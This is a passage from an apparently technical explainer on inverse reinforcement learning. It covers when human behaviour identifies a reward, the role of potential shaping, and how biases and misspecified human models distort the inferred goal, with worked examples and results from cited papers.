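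Under all three models, the guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. If the transition probabilities change slightly in a single state, the rewards that fit the old behaviour will always include pairs at or near distance 1 in the new environment. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless the person's actions don't affect what happens next.

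These are worst cases, and prior knowledge can exclude them, though the data alone never will. For example, if the assistant knows that the reward is nonzero for only one particular step, no two candidates can differ by potential shaping.

Economists face a version of this problem. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic models, which held that people's decision rules change when government policy does. A model that only fits past decisions may therefore fail to predict the effect of a new policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades, whose effect depends on what investors want from trading.

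### Keeping every reward that fits

An assistant can avoid guessing by computing the feasible reward set, which contains every reward compatible with the person's behaviour. For an optimal person, *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines it as all rewards under which no action beats following the person's own policy:

$$\left\{R : Q_\pi(s,a) \le V_\pi(s) \ \text{ for all } s, a\right\}$$

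where $V_\pi(s)$ is the value of following that policy from state $s$. Ng and Russell's inequalities in the previous section describe such a set for rewards that depend only on the state.

In the shop example, the set includes the shaped reward for every possible value of Φ(shop). An assistant planning with γ = 0.5 can calculate that the detour looks better when that value is above 1.25 and worse when it is below. This shows that the evidence doesn't determine whether the detour is better, so the assistant can ask the person or make a cautious choice.

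Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved how much data any method needs to estimate this set in the worst case. For a task of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of samples grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

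Doubling the length of the task multiplies the minimum number of samples by eight. A simple method that samples every state and action equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this minimum. The assistant cannot choose what to sample when it has only a fixed batch of recordings. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work on that case, in which one estimated set lies inside the feasible set and another contains it.

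More data makes the estimate of the feasible set more accurate, but it can't remove the true ambiguity. Narrowing the set further requires outside information. Econometricians often assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Kang's example is a model of bus maintenance that takes the cost of a new engine as given. Behaviour, transitions and the discount factor then determine all the other rewards. In the shop example, it would be enough to know that the reward for leaving the shop is just the penalty for the walk, since that forces Φ(shop) to be zero. But if the assumed value is wrong, the result is a shaped version of the true reward, with all the risks described above.

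### Watching in more than one environment

The other source of information is the same person's behaviour in different circumstances. Suppose the person in the shop example is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, both the true and the shaped reward predict that they take the detour 29% of the time. If we could also watch them when their discount factor was 0.5, the true reward would predict 38% and the shaped one 97%. If Φ(shop) is the only unknown, these additional observations determine its value.

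Cao and colleagues proved more generally that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of transitions, can determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere. This constant doesn't affect any choice in a task that runs indefinitely.

Rolland and colleagues turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. Each environment has its own unknown state values, $v^1$ and $v^2$, but the reward is the same in both. Writing the reward in terms of each and setting the two expressions equal gives, for every action $a$,

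$$(I - \gamma_1 T^1_a)\,v^1 - (I - \gamma_2 T^2_a)\,v^2 = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \pi^2_a - \log \pi^1_a\right)$$

where $T_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ and $\pi_a$ lists the probability of taking it in each state. With $S$ states there are $2S$ unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when these equations fix all but one of them, or in algebraic terms when their matrix has rank $2S - 1$.

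The condition is often easy to meet in simulation. It held in all 100 pairs of random environments that Rolland and colleagues generated, each with 18 states and five actions. On a grid of 100 squares, changing the probability of a random move from 20% to 40% was enough to meet it.

But it always fails if the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather or the stock market. A person may enjoy sunny days, but they can't cause one, so their choices won't show this. This gap can be harmless, because the missing information may not affect choices in the next environment either. Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward learned in two environments is safe in a third exactly when watching the person in the third would add nothing.

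Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with wind blowing in one of four directions. The reward remained ambiguous however many demonstrators they added. But after four demonstrators, each in different wind conditions, any reward that fitted all of them also gave the best policy under new wind conditions. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, rewards learned at two low levels of random shocks also worked at a much higher level. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, they could recover it exactly.

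These results assume that each demonstrator's policy is fully known and that the demonstrators' circumstances differ in useful ways. Nobody can set a person's discount factor, but Rolland and colleagues point out that one person in a changing environment can serve as several demonstrators, if the person adapts to the changes and keeps the same goals.

### Choosing the environments

An assistant needs far fewer observations if it can choose the environments in which it watches a person act. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer that can set up any environment. For a reward over $d$ states, the number of environments needed for an error of ε grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, so each halving of the error requires a fixed number of extra environments. If the choice of environments is limited, the paper suggests picking the one expected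 to rule out the most candidate rewards.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more practical version, in which demonstrations are hard to get but the environment is easy to change. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list and watches the person act in it. The aim is to infer a reward whose best policy does well in every environment on the list.

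The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment $E$ it computes a matrix $H_E$, which measures how strongly the person's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the weights. Changes that amount to potential shaping get a response of zero. Adding up the matrices from all past rounds gives $H_k$, the information collected so far. The information gain from environment $E$ is

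$$g_k(E) = \left\| H_k^{-1/2}\, H_E\, H_k^{-1/2} \right\|$$

The calculation uses a generalised inverse where $H_k$ has no ordinary one. The gain is large when behaviour in $E$ depends on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The current estimate may also fail worst in such environments, so the learner picks the environment with the largest gain.

The learner cannot compute the gain without a rough idea of the reward, so it starts with a warm-up phase in which it goes through the environments in turn. Villin and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are on the list. The learner may incur an additional loss in an environment outside the list, and more data cannot remove it because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of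 the listed environments reveal.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and lists of ten environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Listed environments all differ about equally | Listed environments differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
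| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helps most when some environments on the list are near-duplicates and others are unusual. When all of them differ about equally, taking turns is almost as good. As the bottom two rows show, a reward inferred from demonstrations in only one environment did worse than plain copying, so the usual argument for IRL, that a reward carries over to new situations better than a copied policy, does not always hold.

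In a second test, the learner chose among 100 small mazes with three possible goals. When it chose actively without a warm-up, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A person in such a maze wanders evenly over the open squares, which shows that they value those squares equally.

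The version without a warm-up did best in both tests, but the proofs cover only the version with one. The right warm-up length depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues cannot compute it and instead use a third of the demonstrations. The demonstrators were simulated and followed the assumed behavioural model exactly, with a known β. A wrong behavioural model would add further error.

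When an assistant shares a space with a person, its behaviour is part of that person's environment. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study rangers who want to learn what poachers want. If the rangers always patrol the same way, they see only how poachers respond to that patrol. Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games no amount of such data is enough to choose a good new strategy. Their method varies the patrols to provoke informative responses, and quadrupling the number of interactions roughly halves its loss. On the hardest games, no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

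## What happens to the inferred goal when people act suboptimally?

A person in a corridor can have either a snack two steps to the left, worth 1 to them, or a meal five steps to the right, worth 10. A good planner would walk to the meal, but this person plans at most four steps ahead, so they consider only the snack and take it.

Suppose the assistant is given the snack's value, 1, and has to infer the meal's value. If it assumes that the person plans optimally and without discounting, it will conclude that the meal is worth no more than 1, because otherwise the person would have gone to get the meal.

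The next day the person starts one square further to the right. The snack is now three steps away and the meal four, so the person sees both and takes the meal. The only value that fits both trips is exactly 1, which would make the person indifferent between the snack and the meal. With the extra evidence, the assistant infers a precise value that is wrong by a factor of ten.

With the right model, the assistant would learn nothing about the meal from the first trip, because the person would have gone left whatever the meal was worth. It would learn from the second trip that the meal is worth at least as much as the snack.

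Random slips distort the inferred goal much less. Suppose another person plans perfectly but turns the wrong way on one trip in ten, and the assistant knows this rate. Nine trips to the meal and one to the snack then favour a value of 10 over a value of 0 by about 43 million to one (9⁸).

The short-sighted person makes the same error every time. An assistant that uses the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, and treats each trip from the original square as one choice between snack and meal, gives the snack a probability of 73% if the meal is worth 0 and 0.012% if it is worth 10. Each trip favours the wrong value, 0, by about 5,900 to one, and after three trips the odds against the true value are about 200 billion to one. A lower β slows this, but the assistant's belief still moves towards the wrong value.

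### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

The corridor simplifies an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), which compares eight departures from rational planning. The paper uses simulated people because an experimenter cannot choose which bias a real person has or check an inferred reward against the person's actual reward.

Each bias changes one part of the Bellman equation. In the table, $r$ is the immediate reward and $V$ is the value of the next state. The equation normally combines them as $r + \gamma V$.

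| Part changed | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | Random error | Replace the maximum with a Boltzmann-weighted average |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power $n$ and rescale |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by $\exp(\omega \times \text{value of the outcome})$ and rescale |
| Reward | Loss aversion | Replace a gain $r$ with $\log(1+r)$, and a loss of size $r$ with $-c\log(1+r)$ |
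| Adding present and future | Caring only about the best moment | Replace the sum with the larger of $r$ and $(1-\alpha)r + \alpha V$ |
| Discounting | Impatience | Lower γ |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Stop after $h$ rounds of updating |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Use $(r+V)/(1+kV)$ |

Hyperbolic discounting means discounting the near future steeply and the distant future gently. The person in the corridor has a short horizon of $h = 4$.

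The main experiment used 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each had an unknown reward with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The assistant watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its belief exactly by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally assigned to the true reward. An assistant that ignores the behaviour and considers all 64 candidates equally likely scores log 64, or about 4.16, so a higher score means that watching the person made the assistant's inference worse.

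### When a bias reveals more than rationality does

In one set of tests, Chan and colleagues gave the assistant exact knowledge of which bias the person had and how strong it was. Every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the assistant inferred the reward better than it did from a rational person, and the advantage grew with more data. The researchers had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps, strong optimism (ω = 3.16) gave the best results, followed by the illusion-of-control model with $n$ = 0.1 and then random error with β = 10. Despite the model's name, a person with $n$ = 0.1 underestimates their control and treats the possible outcomes as almost equally likely.

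A second test, on an icy five-by-five grid, shows where the extra information comes from. One move in five slips sideways, falling into a hole gives a reward of −10, and two squares hold rewards worth between 0 and 4. If the far reward is worth 4, a rational person takes a detour around the hole to reach it, whether the near reward is worth 0 or 1. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the near reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so only the short-sighted person's behaviour distinguishes the two cases.

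Mutual information puts a number on this. It is the amount by which knowing the person's policy reduces uncertainty about the reward parameters θ:

$$I(\theta; \pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. On average, no inference method can improve on the prior's log loss by more than this amount.

Occasional mistakes can show how much better one action is than another. Chan and colleagues proved that rational behaviour can have zero mutual information with the reward while Boltzmann-rational behaviour has the maximum. Suppose one action earns θ, a whole number from 1 upwards, and another earns nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever θ is, but a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. In practice the assistant sees only a limited number of choices, and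 it would need a great many to tell 99.988% (θ = 9) from 99.995% (θ = 10).

In the third test, a simulated driver tried to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The assistant had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. The table shows the results for drivers who planned three, five or seven steps ahead.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Similarity of inferred to true weights (second method) |
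|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The drivers with the longest horizon all merged similarly, so the assistant learned almost nothing. Those with shorter horizons merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The information gained is about what the assistant would get if it could only sort the four weights into two groups. An even split gives 0.69, and separating one weight from the other three gives 0.56. The last column comes from an approximate method that returns a single best estimate. Although its search started at the true weights, it ended far from them for the seven-step driver.

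### Mistaking a bias for noise

In another set of tests, the assistant assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 when the simulated person had a different bias. This mismatch harmed inference far more than any difference between the biases did when the assistant modelled them correctly. In some cases the assistant would have done better to ignore the person and keep its prior. The same thing happens in the corridor, where an even prior over 0 and 10 gives the true value a probability of one half, and three observed trips reduce it to almost zero.

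A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an assistant that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. An assistant that confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, assuming a low discount factor for a person who had a short horizon or the reverse, also did better than the one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

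We can check this in the corridor example. Suppose the assistant assumes that the person plans optimally with a discount factor of 0.4. At the start of the first trip, the snack is then worth 0.4, and the meal is worth its value times 0.4⁴. Because the person chooses the snack, the assistant infers that the meal's value is at most 1/0.4³, or about 15.6. From the second trip, it infers that the value is at least 1/0.4, or 2.5. The assistant's model of the person is still wrong, but the range from 2.5 to 15.6 includes the true value of 10.

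Chan and colleagues note that a robot can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one only if it has a precise model of the bias. They also propose training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly so that robots can learn more from them, but they did not test this with people. Each of their simulated people had one bias, whereas real people have a mixture, probably including some that psychologists have not yet described.

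### Can a small modelling error ruin the inference?

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi^*/\tilde\pi)$ over the person's actions, where $\pi^*$ is the probability that the person takes an action and $\tilde\pi$ is the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two agree completely.

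The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person whose behavior differs arbitrarily little from the model, in every state and for every reward, but whose true reward is far from the one the assistant infers. This can happen even with typical demonstrations, since each recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take.

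In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person makes a single choice, a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ sets whether the person values high numbers (θ near 1) or low ones (θ near 0). The assistant sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is about 1. But this person's θ is near 0, and they are oddly drawn to a tiny interval around 1. They are a billion times more likely to choose a number in that interval than the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, the model still matches the person's behavior almost everywhere. The inference fails because the odd attraction is exactly where the observed choice falls, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

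The encouraging result rules out such quirks by assuming that policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve always bends downwards by at least some amount $c$. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\right)\right]$$

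where θ* is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and the right-hand side averages over the states the person visits. The bound is linear in the model's error, but it applies to the squared distance, so halving the guaranteed distance means cutting the model's error to a quarter.

Log-concavity fails if an action becomes less appealing as θ rises and then more appealing again. This can happen in ordinary tasks, such as Hong and colleagues' example of a grid of nine squares where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

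They also derived limits on the model's error for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the assistant assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\ |\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. The limit shrinks in proportion to the gap between the discount factors, but it can be too loose to use. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it comes to 200. A model that gives both actions even odds never has a divergence above 0.69.

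The experiments went better than these limits suggest. In three small gridworlds, the simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted future rewards too steeply, and the assistant had to infer how much reaching the goal was worth. The reward error stayed small whenever the divergence was small. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the assistant had to infer the pad's position from simulated players who misjudged the craft's acceleration or were still learning the game.

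They then collected games from ten people and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues used this policy as the demonstrator and gave the assistant a series of human models, starting with a nearly optimal player and ending with the policy itself. The error in the inferred position fell as the human model became more accurate.

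This is better evidence than a simulated bias, because nobody had to specify the players' errors in advance, and the inferred goal can be checked against the game's true one. But the unknown reward was a single number, and the imitation combined ten people into a single model. The models also improved by moving straight towards the right answer, which a researcher can't arrange without knowing that answer. Kim and colleagues' 2026 tests also used human players, but they scored predictions of the next action, and good predictions don't show that a method has found the person's goal.

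### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors an assistant can make about a person and still be certain of a good result, given unlimited data. A result is good by one standard if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward, and by the other if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The table assumes that the assistant knows the person's discount factor and the transition probabilities.

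| Assumed model | Best policies are correct if | Full ranking is correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The person is optimal and sometimes takes every action that ties for best | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | The person fits the model, with any weight on entropy |

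The optimality model works only if the person makes no errors. The Boltzmann-rational model can work despite errors, because the inferred reward ranks the actions in each state by how often the person takes them. If the most frequent action in each state is the best one, the inferred reward has the right best policy, even if the person is careful in some situations and careless in others. This condition does not hold for the short-sighted person, who most often takes the wrong action from the original square.

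An assistant that assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is 10 will infer rewards ten times too large. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, so a wrong β is harmless with unlimited data. It can still matter a great deal over two or three steps, or when the assistant already knows the scale of the rewards. In the kitchen example, where the mug was always worth 1, the choice of β determined whether the robot fetched the milk.

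Errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious, and no standard model is guaranteed to tolerate them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would give one. On the paper's scale from 0 (same ranking) to 1 (opposite ranking), any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one. Almost any two unrelated rewards are about that far apart, so the guarantee is no better than for a reward picked at random. The cause is potential shaping, as in the shop example. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an assistant is unlikely to have the exact value.

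A small error in a person's beliefs about transition probabilities can also cause a large error in the inferred goal. Suppose a path is dry 51% of the time, but the person believes it is dry only 50% of the time. They value a dry walk at 1,000 and a wet one at −1,000, so they act as if the path is worth nothing. An assistant that knows the true odds, and assumes the person knows them too, will conclude that the path is worth nothing to this person, when it is actually worth 20 on average. The one-percentage-point error has this large an effect because the two rewards are huge and nearly cancel.

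Small errors in the observed behaviour can also make the inferred goal wrong. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses an option 50.25% of the time if it is better than the alternative by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate proved that considering only large rewards doesn't avoid this problem, because a reward can be large and still consist almost entirely of potential shaping.

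### How the theorems fit together

Hong and colleagues' guarantee does not contradict Skalse and Abate's counterexamples. The guarantee is a bound for one true reward, averaged over possible sets of demonstrations. Skalse and Abate ask whether any reward could mislead the assistant, so a single bad case is enough to rule out a guarantee that covers every reward.

They also disagree about whether behaviour can identify the reward. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and strong log-concavity has a similar effect. If two different rewards produced the same policy, strong log-concavity would require every action to be more likely under the reward halfway between them than under either one, which is impossible because the actions' probabilities must add up to 1. The assumption therefore excludes every pair of rewards that differ only by potential shaping, and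 the counterexamples about discounting depend on such pairs.

The papers also measure distance differently. Hong and colleagues compare the reward parameters directly. By that measure, the assistant that assumed β = 1 instead of 10 has made a large error, because its rewards are ten times too big, but by Skalse and Abate's measure it has made none. Conversely, a very small reward and its negative have similar parameters but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore argue that comparing parameters directly is a poor guide to whether a reward is safe to act on. They also object that log-concavity is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that someone who relies on their bound when the assumption fails could get a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

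How much a small modelling error matters therefore depends on how many kinds of reward the assistant considers. In Hong and colleagues' experiments only one number was unknown, which ruled out potential shaping, and more accurate human models led to more accurate inferred rewards. The corridor example also has only one unknown, but its modelling error was large, because the assistant gave the person's choice a probability of 0.012% if the meal was worth 10. An assistant that can assign a separate reward to every step can go wrong in many more ways, unless its prior favours simple rewards. The theorems do not show how often this happens with real people.

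### Options the person never considered

An assistant can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of someone buying peanuts. The shop sells a cheap pack with plain packaging and an expensive one with flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

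The error comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over the choice set, meaning the options open to the person. Suppose a shopper who wants value for money scores the cheap pack at 2 and the flashy one at 1, while a shopper who likes the packaging scores them the other way round. If the assistant thinks the shopper saw both packs, then with β = 1 and an even prior, one purchase of the flashy pack raises its belief that the shopper likes the packaging to 73%, and five purchases raise it to 99.3%. If the assistant knows that the shopper saw only the flashy pack, the formula gives the purchase a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, and the belief stays at 50% however often the shopper buys it.

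Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch in four simulated gridworlds containing lava. The assistant had to infer how much the person disliked lava and how much they disliked each extra step. Regret is the reward lost by inferring from the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Was the best option open to the person? | Assistant's error about the person's options | Mean regret |
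|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so most mistakes did not change what the assistant did. The first two rows mirror each other because, when the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the true set with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that such losses and gains cancel on average if each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. This condition holds for randomly generated choice sets, but what real people overlook is unlikely to be so balanced.

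The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In one example, the person can choose only between two bad routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. The assistant's model of the person's options leaves out the other bad route and adds several that are shorter and cross less lava. The person therefore seems to have picked the worst route available, and the assistant infers that they like lava and long walks when they dislike both.

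In a more realistic test, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, because they took "goal" to mean the place to finish. The assistant treated the goal as one source of reward among others and also considered a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. To the assistant, the person seemed to have rejected that route, so it got the rewards badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666.

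Some of these errors are easy to detect. If the person does something the assistant had treated as impossible, the assistant can tell that its choice set is wrong and fall back on cautious behaviour. For the rest, Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. This would not have helped with the peanuts, because the robot's mistake was to include a pack that the shopper never saw.

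## Does it help to model particular human limits?

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who misjudges how long a paper will take. An assistant that treats the misjudgement as random noise cannot infer whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later than they did. If its model includes people's tendency to underestimate how long work takes, it can infer that the student wanted to finish earlier.

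Researchers have built versions of IRL for several specific human limits. Each version changes one part of the standard behavioural model and needs extra information.

### Plans that change as the moment approaches

Someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this reversal by multiplying a reward that is $d$ days away by $1/(1+kd)$. With $k = 1$, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, less than the immediate $100. When the rewards are 30 and 31 days away, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44. Exponential discounting, which uses a constant γ, is the only form of discounting that never produces a reversal.

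*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to go to the gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. With $k = 1$, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 when the person is at home, so it looks worthwhile. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather leave.

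A naive person does not foresee this change of mind, so they join and then go home without exercising, whereas a sophisticated person foresees it and never joins.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built both types into the Boltzmann-rational model. The value of an action $d$ steps in the future is

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\right]$$

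and the person acts on $Q_0$. The two types differ in how they predict their own next action $a'$. The naive person assumes that they will choose it using today's view of the future, $Q_{d+1}$. The sophisticated person knows that they will choose it using $Q_0$, because by then it will be the present.

Suppose an assistant knows the costs of joining and exercising but not the benefit $b$. If it assumes optimal planning, it cannot explain why someone would join and then go home, since staying at home would have been better whatever $b$ is. Under the naive model, joining shows that $b$ is above 27 and leaving shows that it is below 32, a range that includes the true value of 30. If a sophisticated person stays at home, the assistant learns only that $b$ is below 32. An assistant that ignored discounting would conclude from the same choice that $b$ is below 17, and therefore that the person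 does not think exercise is worth the effort.

Evans and colleagues also model a person who may hold false beliefs about the world, as in the food truck example. The assistant then jointly infers the reward, the initial belief, the type of discounting, its strength $k$ and the noise level.

In the main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. She had already passed up a closer branch of the same store, so a simple liking for donuts does not explain her route. The model infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is a naive discounter who values the cafe somewhat more than the donuts, but not so much more that she would have resisted them.

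The model can infer a preference for the option someone chooses less often. After three trips, two of which ended at the donut store, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the third trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% (±7 points) thought the person preferred the cafe, which is compatible with an even split. In another test, 120 people who had seen earlier trips to the cafe and knew that the walker had accurate information rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. These tests show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that it can find anyone's real preferences, because the walkers were fictional.

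### What stays hidden when discounting is hyperbolic

Even an assistant that knows exactly how someone discounts cannot recover everything it needs. Suppose the person at the gym enjoys joining (+19), hates leaving without exercising (−40) and hates exercising even more (−56), while the later benefits are still worth 30. The table compares this reward with the original.

| Plan | Original reward, hyperbolic | Alternative reward, hyperbolic | Original reward, no discounting | Alternative reward, no discounting |
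|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join and exercise | 1 | 1 | 13 | −7 |
| Join and go home | −1 | −1 | −1 | −21 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the gym, leaving is worth 1 more than exercising under both rewards, so a naive person behaves the same way in either case. But an assistant might want to plan without discounting, because the person's impatience is a weakness rather than part of what they want. It should then encourage them to join and exercise under the original reward, but tell them to stay at home under the alternative.

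Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. When naive or sophisticated people choose according to a Boltzmann formula, their behaviour determines the reward only up to a form of potential shaping adapted to their discounting. In nearly every task with a fixed maximum length, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting. This holds unless the person and the assistant discount the next step equally.

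Modelling the bias correctly therefore explains the behaviour, but the assistant needs outside knowledge before it can justifiably remove the bias and plan using the preferences that remain. In the gym example, knowing that nobody enjoys paying the fee is enough to rule out the alternative explanation.

### Wrong ideas about how things work

Someone steering a robot with a joystick may believe that pushing left moves the robot right. Standard IRL would infer that they want whatever is on the left. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead assume that people act nearly optimally given how they believe the world works. The assistant has to learn a person's internal dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities that person believes in.

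It cannot learn these by watching what happens after each action, because that shows only how the real world works. Reddy and colleagues therefore begin with training tasks whose rewards are known. For each task $i$, they look for Q-values that make the person's actions likely and also satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right]$$

where $T$ is the unknown internal dynamics, shared by all the tasks, and $V_i$ is the soft value from maximum entropy IRL. Once the assistant has estimated $T$, it can use it in place of the true dynamics to infer rewards in new tasks.

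Training on one task is not enough, because the person's actions would fit a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues prevent this by using several tasks with different goals, or by assuming that people confuse the effects of the available actions but do not imagine impossible effects. The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed, so it is better suited to practised users who still find the controls unintuitive than to beginners.

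In a simulated grid world, IRL with the learned dynamics recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, while IRL with the true dynamics did not. Reddy and colleagues also tested the approach on 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The method inferred from the players' unassisted games that they acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant used this estimate to work out where each player expected a key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would really take it there.

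Players landed significantly more often and crashed less with this help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. This is good evidence that the model is useful, but weaker evidence that it describes what players believed. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The study with people did not test reward inference, since the assistant needed only the player's next intended position.

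### Attitudes to risk

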